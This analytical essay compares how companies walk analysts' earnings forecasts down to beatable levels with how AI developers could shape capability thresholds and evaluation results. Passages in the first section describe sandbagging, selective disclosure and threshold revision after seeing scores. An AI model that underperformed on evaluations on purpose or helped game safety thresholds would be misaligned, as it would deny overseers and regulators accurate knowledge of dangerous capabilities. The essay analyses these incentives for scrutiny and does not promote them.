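# How evaluated AI developers and systems can shape the bar they are judged against

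## Who sets the bar, and what it means to move it

Judging a performance means comparing a result with a standard. Investors compare a company's quarterly profit with the profit they expected. Customers compare an AI model's test scores with those of its rivals, and regulators may compare the same scores with a level of ability that someone has marked as dangerous. Often, those being judged have some influence over the standard as well as the result. This has been studied most in listed companies, where accounting researchers have gathered evidence since the 1990s that managers steer forecasts of their own profits down to a level they can then exceed. AI developers can also influence the standard, because they announce what to expect of their models, choose which test results to publish and often write the danger thresholds themselves. There is far less evidence on whether they use this influence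 as company managers do.

The evaluated party is the company, AI developer or AI system being judged. The evaluator is whoever judges it, which may be a stock analyst, an outside testing group, a regulator, an investor or the public. The bar is the standard the evaluator compares the result with. The surprise is the result minus what the evaluator expected just before the announcement.

### A miss that becomes a beat

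Stock analysts estimate what listed companies will earn and advise investors on their shares. They get much of their information from the companies' own managers, and *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) cites press reports of managers shunning analysts who had issued unfavourable forecasts. A consensus forecast combines the forecasts of all the analysts who follow a company into one number. Richardson and colleagues used the median.

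Suppose that early in a quarter the consensus forecast for a company's profit is 100 cents a share. During the quarter the managers tell analysts that business is slow, and the consensus falls to 92. The company then reports 95. That same 95 cents misses the opening forecast by 5 cents but beats the forecast on the day of the announcement by 3.

Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999), in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, gave each step of this path a name. The forecast error is actual profit minus the earliest forecast, the revision is the latest forecast minus the earliest, and the surprise is actual profit minus the latest forecast. It follows that

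forecast error = revision + surprise

−5 = −8 + 3

The opening forecast and the actual profit fix the left-hand side. What managers say during the quarter changes only how much of the bad news arrives early, as a revision, and how much arrives on the day results are announced. Had the consensus stayed at 100, the whole −5 would have come as a surprise; any final forecast below 95 makes the surprise positive. If investors cared only about the total, managers would gain nothing by guiding the forecast down to 92. But Bartov and colleagues found that share prices also respond to the surprise, so managers might have a reason to do it.

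### Forecasts, thresholds and baselines

A forecast is only one kind of bar. In *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999), Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser identified three levels of profit that executives work to reach: anything above zero, the profit of the same period a year earlier, and the analysts' forecast. Zero is a fixed threshold and last year's profit is a comparison baseline. The three differ considerably in how far a company can shift them. A company can't move zero, so if it is about to report a small loss, it can only try to change the result. Last year's profit is a number the company itself produced, so a very good year makes the next year's bar harder to reach. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Degeorge and colleagues note that it may make executives reluctant to report large gains. The analysts' forecast is the bar a company can most easily influence by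 what it says.

All three kinds also exist in AI. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or guide a novice through laboratory work. Its value depends on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance, because a badly prompted or badly equipped model will score below its ability.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

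These thresholds are less fixed than zero, because the developer writes them and may later revise them. So far, the law largely allows this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has signatories define their own risk tiers, provided the tiers are measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

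The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as comparisons between people who do a task with an AI model and people who do it under a baseline condition, such as internet access without AI. The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's survey, places a model at the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The date matters because if the comparison group could use last year's AI models, each new model would have to show an advantage only over its predecessor, and many small advances could add up to a large one without any single model reaching the "High" level.

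### Targets and ceilings

An evaluated party wants to exceed some bars, called targets, and stay under others, called ceilings. The standard example of a target is an earnings forecast, while a dangerous-capability threshold is a ceiling. The evaluated party benefits from a lower target or a higher ceiling because either is easier to meet.

Company profits are nearly always measured against targets. An AI developer may want the same model to clear one bar and stay below another. Customers pay for ability, so the developer has reason to advertise it. On its launch page for the model Claude Fable 5, the AI company Anthropic reported the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark. But a model that crosses a capability threshold brings stronger security requirements, restrictions on use and possibly delay. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain conditions for halting deployment.

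Both pressures can be present in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, reports new record scores on several outside benchmarks. In it, Anthropic also judges that the model falls short of the company's CB-2 threshold, the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences. These findings are consistent, because a model can be excellent at protein design and still be unable to stand in for a weapons expert. Still, a developer in this position has a reason to try harder to draw out the model's full ability on the tests it advertises than on the tests it would rather not pass, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations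 in-house.

Having an incentive does not show that the company acted on it, and the same card contains admissions that do not help the company commercially. Anthropic accepted that the model meets the lower CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A result on manipulation is harder to interpret. A variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. These reasons are respectable, but they come from the company being evaluated, which set the threshold and had an interest in explaining the result away, and readers of the card have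 little means of weighing them independently.

### Moving the bar and moving the result

Expectations management means changing what the evaluator expects in order to change how a result looks. In the example, the drop in the forecast from 100 to 92 counts if the managers caused it so that they could beat the forecast later. Results management means changing the reported result itself. Degeorge and colleagues, who call it earnings management, describe two forms. Managers can change the business, by postponing maintenance or cutting prices to bring sales forward, or they can use their discretion in the accounts, for example by failing to mark down stale inventory. A company heading for 95 could then report 100 and meet the original forecast, usually by reducing profit in a later period. Expectations management doesn't move profit between periods. A company can also do both, by guiding analysts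 to 97 and then raising reported profit from 95 to 97. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of results management is tuning a model to a particular test, so that the score rises by more than the ability does.

An AI developer or an AI system could influence how a result compares with its bar in three ways. Guidance, meaning the evaluated party's statements about its own future results, affects expectations. Selective disclosure, or showing some results and withholding the rest, can affect either expectations before a result or how the result itself appears. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, either by the system itself or as arranged by its developer. This lowers the result, so it is useful when the bar is a ceiling to stay below, though a low score can also become an easy baseline for later results.

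Honest forecasting error and the justified revision of a bad standard can both look much like expectations management from outside. In the case of error, analysts may have been wrong at 100, and managers may be wrong in turn at 92. In a justified revision, someone replaces a bar that measured the wrong thing with one that measures the right thing. Such a revision can also be expectations management, because its merit makes it justified whatever its purpose.

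### A cautious but sincere forecast

The manager in the example may have told analysts 92 in good faith. In *Are all management earnings forecasts created equal?*, Kim and Park (2012) tried to sort such statements by motive, using 22,785 quarterly profit forecasts that companies issued between 1995 and 2005. They compared each forecast with the analysts' consensus before it and the actual profit after it. They classed a forecast as expectations management if it was at or below both numbers, unless all three were equal. Of the remaining forecasts, they counted those that were closer to the actual profit than the consensus was as communication. The shares were 48 percent for expectations management, 45 percent for communication and 7 percent for other motives.

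With a consensus of 100 and a profit of 95, this rule classes a forecast of 92 as expectations management and a forecast of 97 as communication. Yet both forecasts correctly indicated that the consensus was too high, and both were closer to the actual profit. The manager could not have known, when giving the forecast, whether it would prove too high or too low. If analysts were far too optimistic, a sincere manager whose estimates err equally often in each direction would be classed as managing expectations about half the time. This would happen even more often with forecasts that set a minimum, because Kim and Park recorded "at least 92" as 92.

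Kim and Park found that the class is associated with insider share sales soon after the announcement, as one would expect if some of the managers had a reason to want earnings to beat expectations. But the class also contains the most accurate forecasts of the three, with an average miss of 0.19 percent of the share price against 0.28 percent for communication. The 48 percent figure therefore counts forecasts that turned out a certain way and doesn't show how many managers had a certain motive.

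The manager's private estimate at the time would settle whether a forecast was sincere. A forecast of 92 is sincere if the manager privately expected 92, but it is expectations management if the manager expected 95 and said 92 so that a result of 95 would look good. Openly declared caution ("we expect 95 but are sure only of 92") is also sincere, because it leaves the evaluator free to choose the bar. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) uses something close to managers' private estimates, because listed Japanese firms supply forecasts to confidential government surveys as well as publishing them. The public forecasts tended to be more pessimistic than the confidential ones.

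### A threshold changed just before the crossing

The other hard case is a bar that someone changes for a good reason at a suspicious moment. Researchers who run clinical trials have long faced this problem. They name a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment, in advance because not doing so invites bias and manipulation. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation of a Randomized Clinical Trial?*, nonetheless accepts that new information, such as the results of other trials, can merit changing the endpoint midway.

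ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, changed its registered primary endpoint in January 2018, eleven months before its estimated completion. The original endpoint was cardiovascular death or nonfatal heart attack, and the new one added resuscitated cardiac arrest and two kinds of hospital admission. The 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to extend the follow-up or change the endpoint if there were fewer endpoint events across all patients than expected. But the full protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, after the change, and *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that late changes often appear to favour the treatment under study.

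The provision for pooled counts matters because a panel that sees only the total number of events can learn that the trial has too few without learning which treatment is ahead. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which requires researchers to disclose important changes and the reasons for them, gives a similar example, in which a monitoring board noticed low overall mortality during a masked analysis. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* uses a stricter condition, that no data observed in the trial influenced the decision. A change under the ISCHEMIA rule would fail that condition but could still meet the looser one, that the panel does not know which treatment is ahead.

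Suppose that an AI developer's framework requires new safeguards once a model solves 50 of 100 test tasks. The model in training solves 48, and the developer discovers that answers to many of the tasks have been on public websites for months. The score overstates the model's ability, so the developer raises the threshold to 70. This change may well be justified, but the developer had already seen the score, so neither of the conditions from clinical trials holds. It also matters whether the developer would have looked for leaked answers if the model had scored 10. Most tests have real faults, so a developer that looks for them only when a model is about to reach the threshold will find them, and the threshold will rise through a series of revisions that the developer can defend individually.

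## How companies lead analysts to earnings targets they can beat

Accounting researchers use the term "walk-down" for forecasts that start a period too high and end slightly too low just before the company announces its result, as when forecasts fall from 100 to 92 before a profit of 95. Walk-downs are easy to find in records of forecasts and profits. Showing that managers cause them is harder, because managers did much of their talking to analysts in private during the years researchers have studied most. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs, above all whether managers sell their own shares soon after the company beats the forecast.

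### From an optimistic forecast to a share sale

A walk-down starts with forecasts that are too high. A 1998 *Business Week* article, which Richardson and colleagues quote, reported that estimates for large American companies in the S&P 500 tended to start a quarter 5 to 8 percent above the eventual profit. Analysts may start high because they choose to follow companies they already think well of, or because they want to please the companies they follow, but the later steps are the same either way.

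The next step is guidance, which companies don't have to give, though many large ones do, according to Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*. Some guidance is public, such as a company's published forecast for the quarter, and some is given in conversation. The Wall Street Journal (2016) described how investor-relations officials, the staff who deal with shareholders and analysts, tell analysts how their estimates compare with everyone else's. Some companies called analysts to ask whether they had taken the company's guidance into account. These remarks can be accurate and contain no forecast, but an analyst with a high estimate will understand that the company wants it lowered.

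Analysts then lower their estimates, and by the day of the announcement the consensus is slightly below the profit the company is about to report. In Richardson and colleagues' data, the median gap after 1992 was one cent a share. Even a margin this small can matter, because share prices fall further after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size.

In the last step, the company or its insiders sell shares. Many American companies forbid directors and senior officers to trade in the weeks before an earnings announcement, when they know things that investors don't. By 1997 about 80 percent of companies had such blackout periods. Insiders who want to sell therefore tend to do so soon after results come out, and companies usually issue new shares in those weeks too. The amount they raise depends on the share price at that time.

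### The turn to pessimism in the 1990s

Richardson and colleagues traced this path through 53,653 company-quarters (one company's results for one quarter) between 1984 and 2001. They took the consensus forecast at successive points before each earnings announcement, subtracted it from the actual profit, and divided the difference by the share price to make companies comparable.

Early forecasts were too high throughout the period, and analysts lowered them as the announcement approached. In the 1980s the median final forecast was still above the actual profit. From 1992 onwards the median fell below the actual profit before the announcement. For forecasts of annual profit, this happened about two months before the announcement in 1992–1994 and about three months before it from 1995. In the earlier example, a typical consensus in 1985 might have fallen from 100 to 96, so a company that earned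 95 would have narrowly missed it. In 1997 the consensus would have fallen to 94, and the same company would have beaten it.

Ordinary learning could explain the pattern of the 1980s, because analysts who start too high will lower their forecasts towards the actual profit as they receive accurate news. But accurate news gives them no reason to go below the actual profit, so something else must explain why the median forecast did.

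Two changes that fit the timing gave managers more to gain from a high share price in the weeks just after results. First, the average value of the stock options that companies gave their chief executives grew by more than 680 percent between 1980 and 1994, while salaries and bonuses grew by 97 percent. Second, until May 1991, American insiders who bought shares by exercising an option had to hold them for six months or hand over the profit. Regulators then changed the rule so that most could exercise and sell at once.

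The same pattern appeared among companies that existed throughout the period, so the arrival of new kinds of listed company didn't produce it. But much else changed in the 1990s, which makes the timing weak evidence of cause. It is more informative to compare companies whose managers were about to sell with those whose managers were not.

### Inferring guidance from insider sales

Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers intended or what they told analysts. American companies gave much of their guidance privately until a new disclosure rule took effect in October 2000. But the researchers had records of analysts' revisions and of insiders' trades, which insiders must report to the regulator. They reasoned that if managers guide forecasts down so that they can sell shares at a good price, walk-downs should be more common when managers are about to sell.

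Analysts' final forecast was at or below the actual profit in 66 percent of company-quarters in which insiders, as a group, sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the earnings announcement. The figure was 54 percent in the other company-quarters.

That gap could have an innocent explanation. A profit that surprises everyone will beat the final forecast and push up the share price, and insiders may sell simply because the price is high. To address this, Richardson and colleagues looked separately at quarters that opened with a forecast above the eventual profit. In those quarters, the company could meet or beat the final forecast only if analysts had cut their estimates to the actual profit or below. Analysts cut them that far in 27 percent of such quarters when insiders were net sellers afterwards, and in 21 percent when they were not.

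The six-point difference is not large, and the researchers call the size of their quarterly results modest. Part of the difference also reflects the kind of company involved. Companies whose insiders sold shares were larger and more often profitable, and their share prices suggested better growth prospects. The odds of a switch were about 39 percent higher when insiders sold, or about 23 percent higher in the regression with the fullest set of controls for such differences. Selling new shares was also associated with a switch. An issue worth 10 percent of a company's market value in the following quarter went with a 6 percent higher probability of one.

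The comparison makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A disappointing quarter can still end with earnings that beat the final forecast, and insiders may sell after the share price rises. Managers might also notice that analysts have independently cut their forecasts too far, and plan a sale without having influenced them. Richardson and colleagues raise this possibility in a note, but say they know of no specific version that would explain their evidence. Their data show that walk-downs and insider selling go together, and the explanation they find most convincing is that managers caused the walk-downs.

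### The last cent

McVay, Nagar and Tang (2006), in *Trading incentives to meet the analyst forecast*, came to a different answer about guidance by studying only quarters in which profit equalled the final forecast, beat it by one cent, or missed it by one or two cents. In their sample of 21,952 company-quarters from the 1990s, managers' share sales, relative to the shares they owned, were 56 percent higher after the company met or just beat the forecast than after it just missed.

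To check whether managers had guided analysts towards lower targets, the researchers compared analysts' forecasts with those expected from past profits and recent share returns. An unusually low forecast suggests that managers talked it down. Forecasts were lower than expected at companies that narrowly met or beat them, but the difference was no greater where managers went on to sell more shares.

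Where managers later sold more shares, unusual movements in short-term items such as inventory and unpaid bills were more likely to have helped profit reach the forecast. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 8 times in 100 if there were no real link. Better evidence comes from large shareholders and other insiders outside management, who have little power over the accounts. After allowing for the company's performance, McVay and colleagues found no relation between these insiders' sales and whether the company narrowly met or narrowly missed its forecast. If insiders merely sold after good news, this group should have done so too.

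The disagreement with Richardson and colleagues is smaller than it looks. When McVay and colleagues extended the test to every company-quarter, however large the beat or miss, they too found that guidance was associated with managers' share sales. One possible reason is that managers use guidance and accounting at different distances from the target. A few conversations may lower the consensus by several cents but can't set it exactly, whereas an accounting adjustment at the end of the quarter can add the one missing cent to profit. A company whose guidance left the forecast three cents below its profit would not appear in the narrow sample. Neither group tested whether managers use guidance first and accounting second.

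### Guidance given in public

Public guidance leaves a record, so researchers can check what follows it. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) examines guidance from 1995 to 2001. Managers were more likely to issue guidance when analysts' first forecasts were too high and, for a given degree of optimism, when the analysts agreed with one another. About 60 percent of analysts reacted within five days, and analysts were more likely to finish with a forecast that the company could meet or beat.

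The middle of the walk-down does happen in the order its critics describe. But sincere managers also correct overly optimistic analysts, so guidance looks suspicious only if it lowers forecasts too far.

*The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts' forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010) provides some evidence that guidance helps companies meet or beat analysts' expectations. Rees and Twedt collected 8,635 cases of quarterly guidance from 2,751 companies between 1993 and 2006. They paired each case with a company in the same industry that gave no guidance, was of similar size and ended the quarter with nearly the same gap between its profit and the opening forecast. The companies that gave guidance met or beat expectations 79 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those that did not.

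Sixty-three percent of the guidance was below the consensus at the time. Among the companies that guided downwards, 53 percent later reported higher earnings than they had forecast, 22 percent reported exactly what they had forecast, and 25 percent reported less. Sincere forecasts would have been too low about as often as too high. The imbalance suggests that many managers guided lower than they expected, although some may instead have raised reported profit afterwards to beat their own forecast.

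### What a beat is worth

Bartov and colleagues measured the reward for beating the final forecast by comparing quarters in which the total news was the same. If a second company also opens with a consensus of 100 and reports 95, but analysts cut their forecasts only to 97, it misses by 2, whereas the company in the earlier example beat by 3. Using about 75,000 company-quarters from 1983 to 1997, the researchers found that shares in companies that beat the final forecast returned almost 3 percent more over the quarter than shares in companies that missed it.

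This return covers nearly the whole quarter, so it includes any fall in the share price when analysts cut their forecasts. The advantage was only slightly smaller when the forecasts or the accounts looked managed, and the researchers found no sign that it reversed over the following three years.

Rees and Twedt found the opposite for companies that guided analysts down in public. Among companies with the same total news, those that guided down had quarterly returns 9.3 percentage points lower. Beating the forecast at the announcement added only about 2.4 points, so a company that guided down and then beat ended roughly 7 points worse off than a similar company that gave no guidance and missed. Even among companies whose profit fell only 1 to 5 cents short of the opening forecast, the median return was 4.1 points lower for those that gave guidance.

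Companies that issue warnings may also have other bad news, such as the loss of a customer, and investors may be reacting to that. Tucker (2007), whose work Rees and Twedt discuss, corrected for this statistically and found that the penalty disappeared. Rees and Twedt applied a similar correction and still found a penalty of 6.9 points, compared with a reward of 2.0. The penalty also persisted when they accounted for profits over the next three quarters, which should have revealed much of the hidden bad news. Such corrections depend on how well the researcher has modelled a company's decision to give guidance, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. But neither analysis shows that a company gains by warning investors publicly.

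The figures from Rees and Twedt are hard to square with the idea that managers walk forecasts down in order to sell shares. An insider who sells after the announcement gets a price that still reflects the earlier fall, and on these figures would have done better to keep quiet and accept a miss. Their result and that of Bartov and colleagues could both hold if private hints lower forecasts without alarming investors as public warnings do. Bartov and colleagues counted every revision, whatever prompted it, whereas Rees and Twedt counted only explicit public guidance. No one has been able to measure how the private hints themselves affect the share price.

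Managers may also have other motives, or be mistaken. Rees and Twedt mention the fear of lawsuits and the common belief that investors punish companies for holding back bad news. They also cite surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute, an American professional body, showing that the share of members giving earnings guidance fell from 77 percent in 2003 to 51 percent in 2007. They suggest the penalty may be one reason companies stop giving guidance.

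### When the company wants to miss

A manager who is about to buy shares has the opposite interest. Suppose the consensus opens at 90 cents, managers encourage analysts to raise it to 97, and the company then reports 95. Profit is 5 cents higher than analysts first expected, but the company misses the final consensus by 2 cents and its share price may fall. In *The Earnings Numbers Game*, Teoh, Yang and Zhang (2008) call this a walk-up. They looked for both walk-ups and walk-downs in 122,053 company-quarters from 1984 to 2006.

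They compared the first and last forecasts of each quarter with the actual profit. They measured the reward for a walk-down against quarters in which the forecast began too high and stayed too high, and the penalty for a walk-up against quarters in which the forecast began at or below the profit and stayed there. Both comparisons account for the size of the total news and of the final surprise.

| Period | Walk-downs, share of all quarters | Effect of a walk-down on the quarter's return | Walk-ups, share of all quarters | Effect of a walk-up on the quarter's return |
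|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1994 | 17% | +2.5% | 9% | −2.2% |
| 1995–2000 | 22% | +0.5% (not significant) | 6% | −3.1% |
| 2001–2006 | 19% | −0.3% (not significant) | 6% | −2.1% |

By the later 1990s, investors had stopped rewarding companies for walking forecasts down, just when the practice was most common. Yet insiders kept selling more shares after walk-downs until 2000, and that pattern disappeared only in the last period, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Either managers took several years to notice the change, or a higher share price was never their only reason. The figure of nearly 3 percent that Bartov and colleagues found is an average over years in which the reward was shrinking, and it includes companies that beat forecasts without a walk-down.

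Fewer than three in ten of the quarters in which a company met or beat its final forecast involved a walk-down. In the rest, the forecast was already at or below the eventual profit when the quarter began. Some of those low opening forecasts may have resulted from guidance earlier in the year, which a study of single quarters can't detect. Even so, a high rate of beats is not by itself evidence of walk-downs.

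One kind of reversal was far more common than the other. Of the quarters that opened with a forecast above the actual profit, 44 percent ended with the company meeting or beating its final forecast. Of those that opened with a forecast at or below the actual profit, only 12 percent ended in a miss. The imbalance was similar a decade later. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2016 that companies on course to beat their estimates 40 trading days before the announcement missed them just 1 percent of the time.

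Teoh and colleagues found that insiders bought more shares after walk-ups in all three periods. Companies also bought back more shares, though this link was significant only before 1995. Their cash flow in the following quarter was no worse than that of comparison companies, so the lower share price does not seem to have reflected a weaker business.

The evidence that managers arranged these misses is weaker than the evidence for walk-downs. Analysts who raise their forecasts on good news will sometimes raise them too far without any encouragement, and this could plausibly happen in 6 to 9 percent of quarters. Insiders who know that the business is sound might then buy because the shares have become cheap. Teoh and colleagues, like Richardson and colleagues, inferred the guidance from the trades, and they had no record of managers talking a forecast up before a miss.

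## Why evaluators do not fully correct for a lowered bar

Beating the final forecast earned companies almost 3 percent on average in the years to 1997, even though an investor who suspected that a forecast of 92 cents was 3 cents too low could have added the 3 cents and expected a profit of 95. By the late 1990s the business press was writing openly about companies that steered forecasts down, and these walk-downs stayed common even after investors had stopped rewarding them.

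In practice, the bias in forecasts varies from company to company, and investors have to work out which forecasts need adjusting. A steady bias should do little harm. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* compares two analysts. One is always three cents too low, and the other is two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. The first has the larger average error but is more useful, because investors can add three cents and know the profit exactly.

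Investors seem to correct only partly for forecasts that are set too low. *Do Investors Fully Unravel Persistent Pessimism in Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts?* (2018) found that when past forecasts for a company were too pessimistic, its next reported earnings were more likely to beat the forecast and its share return around the announcement tended to be higher. Investors could have looked up those past errors beforehand, so if they had corrected fully, returns would not have shown this pattern. *Expectations Management and Stock Returns* (Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found that companies likely to manage expectations had lower returns before their earnings announcements and higher returns during them, quarter after quarter.

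### Good news that stays out of the forecast

Analysts are better placed than most investors to correct a low forecast, since they write it. Berger, Ham and Kaplan (2019), in *Do Analysts Say Anything About Earnings Without Revising Their Earnings Forecasts?*, studied what else analysts published about a company while leaving their forecast for the current quarter unchanged. The data covered 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies over 71 quarters, from 1999 to 2016. An analyst might raise the target for the share price, raise the forecasts for later quarters, or write that the company would probably do better than forecast. All three predicted the error in the analyst's own forecast for the current quarter. The analysts had relevant information and published it, but left it out of the forecast used to judge whether the company beat expectations.

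Analysts left good news out of their current-quarter earnings forecasts more often than bad news. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies’ current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* (2019) puts the likelihood of a cut to the current quarter's forecast at 19.5 percent and of a rise at about 13 percent. For price targets and later quarters together, rises were more likely (11.2 percent) than cuts (9.3 percent). The researchers also read reports by 142 randomly chosen analysts. Where analysts had left their forecasts unchanged, the reports contained about 30 percent more predictions that earnings would beat the forecast than predictions that they would fall short.

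This habit can produce a walk-down without any misleading guidance. Suppose an analyst starts with a forecast of 100 cents a share, learns of a lost order that will cost 8 cents a share, and later learns of a saving worth 3 cents, which makes her best estimate 95. If she cuts the forecast to 92 for the lost order and mentions the saving only in her report, the company will beat the forecast by 3 cents. Its managers don't have to mislead her, or even ask for a low forecast, if she already knows that they would like one.

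Analysts leave good news out of their earnings forecasts more often than bad news because they need managers to talk to them. Kaplan told Washington University in St. Louis that "upsetting them is not really an option". Clients who pay for the full report still get the good news, and Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls* says large clients don't much value accuracy in the forecast. People who see only the forecast get a number that is too low. Berger and colleagues also found that analysts leave news out to stay near the consensus or avoid very small revisions, but neither habit explains why they omit good news more often.

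Too few investors seem to be as suspicious of an unrevised forecast as a buyer is of a seller who withholds evidence, since buying shares in companies whose price targets and reports suggested they would beat the forecast would have earned abnormally high returns.

A sharper test of motive compares analysts who receive the same guidance but stand to gain different things from it. *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) does this with 4,985 company-quarters between 1994 and 2005. Investment banks earn fees for selling a company's new shares, so their analysts have a reason to please a company that may soon issue some. When a company announced a share issue within the next year, analysts built 27 percent more of its guidance into their forecasts than would be expected from its credibility and usefulness.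 Their errors grew by 40 percent as a result, which makes it unlikely that the guidance was just better than usual.

Analysts at investment banks gave the same guidance more weight than independent analysts did, and those whose banks won the business gave it more weight than the rest. They raised their forecasts to follow guidance as well as lowering them, so they seem to have been giving managers whatever forecast managers wanted.

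### The top of the published range

After the American disclosure rule of October 2000 restricted private guidance, companies increasingly published their forecasts as ranges. Most readers would take "90 to 94 cents" as a forecast of 92. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?*, tested that reading on 30,106 ranges for quarterly profit between 1996 and 2010. They measured where the actual profit fell:

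position = (actual profit − midpoint) ÷ half the width of the range

In the example, a profit of 92 scores 0 and a profit of 94 scores 1. The median score was 0 for 1996–2001 and 1 for 2002–2010. In the later period, profit was above the top of the range 46 percent of the time and below it 38 percent of the time. If managers' private expectations were right on average, those expectations were near the top of the range. Analysts barely adjusted for this, and their consensus after the guidance stayed close to the midpoint. A typical company in the example would therefore have faced a forecast of about 92 and reported about 94.

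Reported profit is an imperfect substitute for what managers expected, because they can also raise the reported figure. Ciconte and colleagues therefore looked at 4,093 company-quarters with at least two forecast ranges. The last range, issued about 45 days before the announcement, was more pessimistic relative to profit than the first, issued about 110 days before. Both ranges refer to the same reported profit, so accounting adjustments are unlikely to explain the shift. But some of the pessimism was probably sincere. The median score rose to 2 in 2009 and 2010, when managers may have expected a worse economy than they got.

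Investors corrected more than analysts did. Share prices moved on the day of the guidance as though investors took the top of the range to be the manager's real expectation, and prices did not clearly fall unless even the top was below the existing consensus. An investor who reads "90 to 94" this way expects 94, while the official forecast is 92. A profit of 94 then counts as a beat but gives that investor little new information. A company can therefore have a long run of beats that investors largely discount.

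### A reward without naive investors

Versano and Trueman (2013), in *Expectations Management*, showed that investors could reward a company for beating a forecast without being fooled. In their model, profit depends on the company's underlying quality, which partly carries over to the next period, and on temporary market conditions. During the period, the analyst learns about the market conditions and revises the forecast. Investors then judge the company's quality by comparing its reported profit with the forecast.

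With perfectly accurate accounts, the change in the value of a share over the period is

total news + p × surprise

where total news is profit minus the opening forecast, and p is the fraction of a difference in quality that carries over. Take an opening forecast of 100, a profit of 95 and p = 0.5. If the final forecast was 92, investors conclude that market conditions cost the company 8 cents and that its quality added 3, so the share loses 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 cents. If the final forecast was 97, conditions cost only 3 cents and poor quality cost another 2, so the share loses 5 + 1 = 6 cents. Investors pay more for the company that beat because it earned the same profit in a worse market.

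This gives the manager a reason to interfere. In the full model, the manager has an imprecise estimate of profit and gives one forecast to the public and another, privately, to the analyst. The manager can bias either forecast, but doing so lowers the manager's payoff. A lower forecast from the analyst makes the company look better, so the manager biases the private guidance downwards. Investors can't see that guidance, so they use the public forecast to guess what it was. A high public forecast suggests that the private guidance was high too. Investors then attribute the analyst's low forecast to a bad market, which makes the company's quality look higher. The manager therefore biases the public forecast upwards.

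On average the manager gains nothing, because investors know the incentives and allow for the usual bias. But a manager who stops alone takes a risk. If investors assume that every forecast is 3 cents too low, a candid manager who guides analysts to 95 cents will seem to expect 98, and a profit of 95 cents will look poor. Versano and Trueman's manager would be better off with a binding promise to give no private guidance. Without one, the manager keeps biasing forecasts and is worse off for it, because investors already expect the bias.

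The evidence supports part of this account. Bartov and colleagues found that companies that beat their forecasts go on to earn more, as they should if a beat is a sign of quality. Rees and Twedt found a penalty for guiding down in public, which also fits because a lower public forecast reduces the share price in the model. But managers in the model have no reason to publish ranges that are too low, as real managers did after 2000. The model also can't explain why past pessimism predicts later returns, because rational investors would already have allowed for it. Investors may reward a beat partly because they sensibly infer quality from it, but they also seem to miss some of the bias.

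The model also yields a testable prediction. If the accounts are unreliable enough, the analyst's forecast becomes a better guide to what the company really earned, and a low forecast then reduces the share price. Investors would penalize companies for beating the forecast, so managers would privately encourage analysts to raise their forecasts.

### Holding back to keep next year's target low

An evaluated party can also keep a future bar low by doing worse today. Bhaskar (2014) describes how Soviet planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or exceeded its current one. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how an enterprise in this position weighs a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later.

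Suppose a company can earn a profit of 110 in each of two years, and its target for the first year is 100. The second year's target will be 100 plus half the amount by which the first year's reported profit exceeds 100. The manager receives one unit of bonus for each unit of profit above target. If the manager reports 110 in the first year, the bonus is 10 that year and 5 the next, when the target is 105. If the manager holds the first year's profit down to 102, the bonus is 2 that year and 9 the next, when the target is 101. The table compares the two choices in this case and in three variations.

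| Conditions | Bonus after reporting 110 | Bonus after reporting 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Same bonus rate in both years, and the missing 8 never appear | 10 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Bonus rate three times as high in the second year | 10 + 15 = 25 | 2 + 27 = 29 |
| The missing 8 appear in the second year's profit | 10 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 17 = 19 |
| Fixed bonus of 10 for any beat, and the company can earn only 104 in the second year | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

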